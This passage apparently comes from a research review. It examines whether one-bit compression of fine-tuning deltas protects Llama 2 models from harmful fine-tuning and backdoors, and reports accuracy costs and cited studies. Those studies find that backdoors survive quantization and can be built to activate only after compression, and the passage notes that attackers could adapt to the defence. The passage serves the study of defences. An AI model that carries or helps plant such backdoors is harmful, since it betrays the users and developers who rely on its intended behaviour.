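Compressing the delta to one bit also weakened the effects of useful training. Fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary instructions raised Llama 2-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 48.2% to 63.9%. With a one-bit delta, accuracy was 57.6%. This drop erased 40% of the gain from fine-tuning, though Liu, Sun and colleagues report it as a loss of just under 10%, measured against the full fine-tuned accuracy. They also varied the precision from 1 to 8 bits per weight on Llama 2-13B. More bits restored accuracy but also made the attacks somewhat more successful. At 2 or 3 bits, accuracy was close to normal and the attacks succeeded slightly more often than at 1 bit.

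Later work gives little reason to treat compression in general as a defence against backdoors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reduced whole models to 8 bits per weight and found that backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time, while every defence it tested stopped working. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies how attackers can even exploit compression, using backdoors that stay inactive in the original model and take effect only once it is compressed. These studies compress all the weights, so they don't directly test one-bit deltas. But the attackers in the one-bit experiments didn't try to get around BitDelta, and an attacker who knew about it could choose training data or weight changes that survive it.
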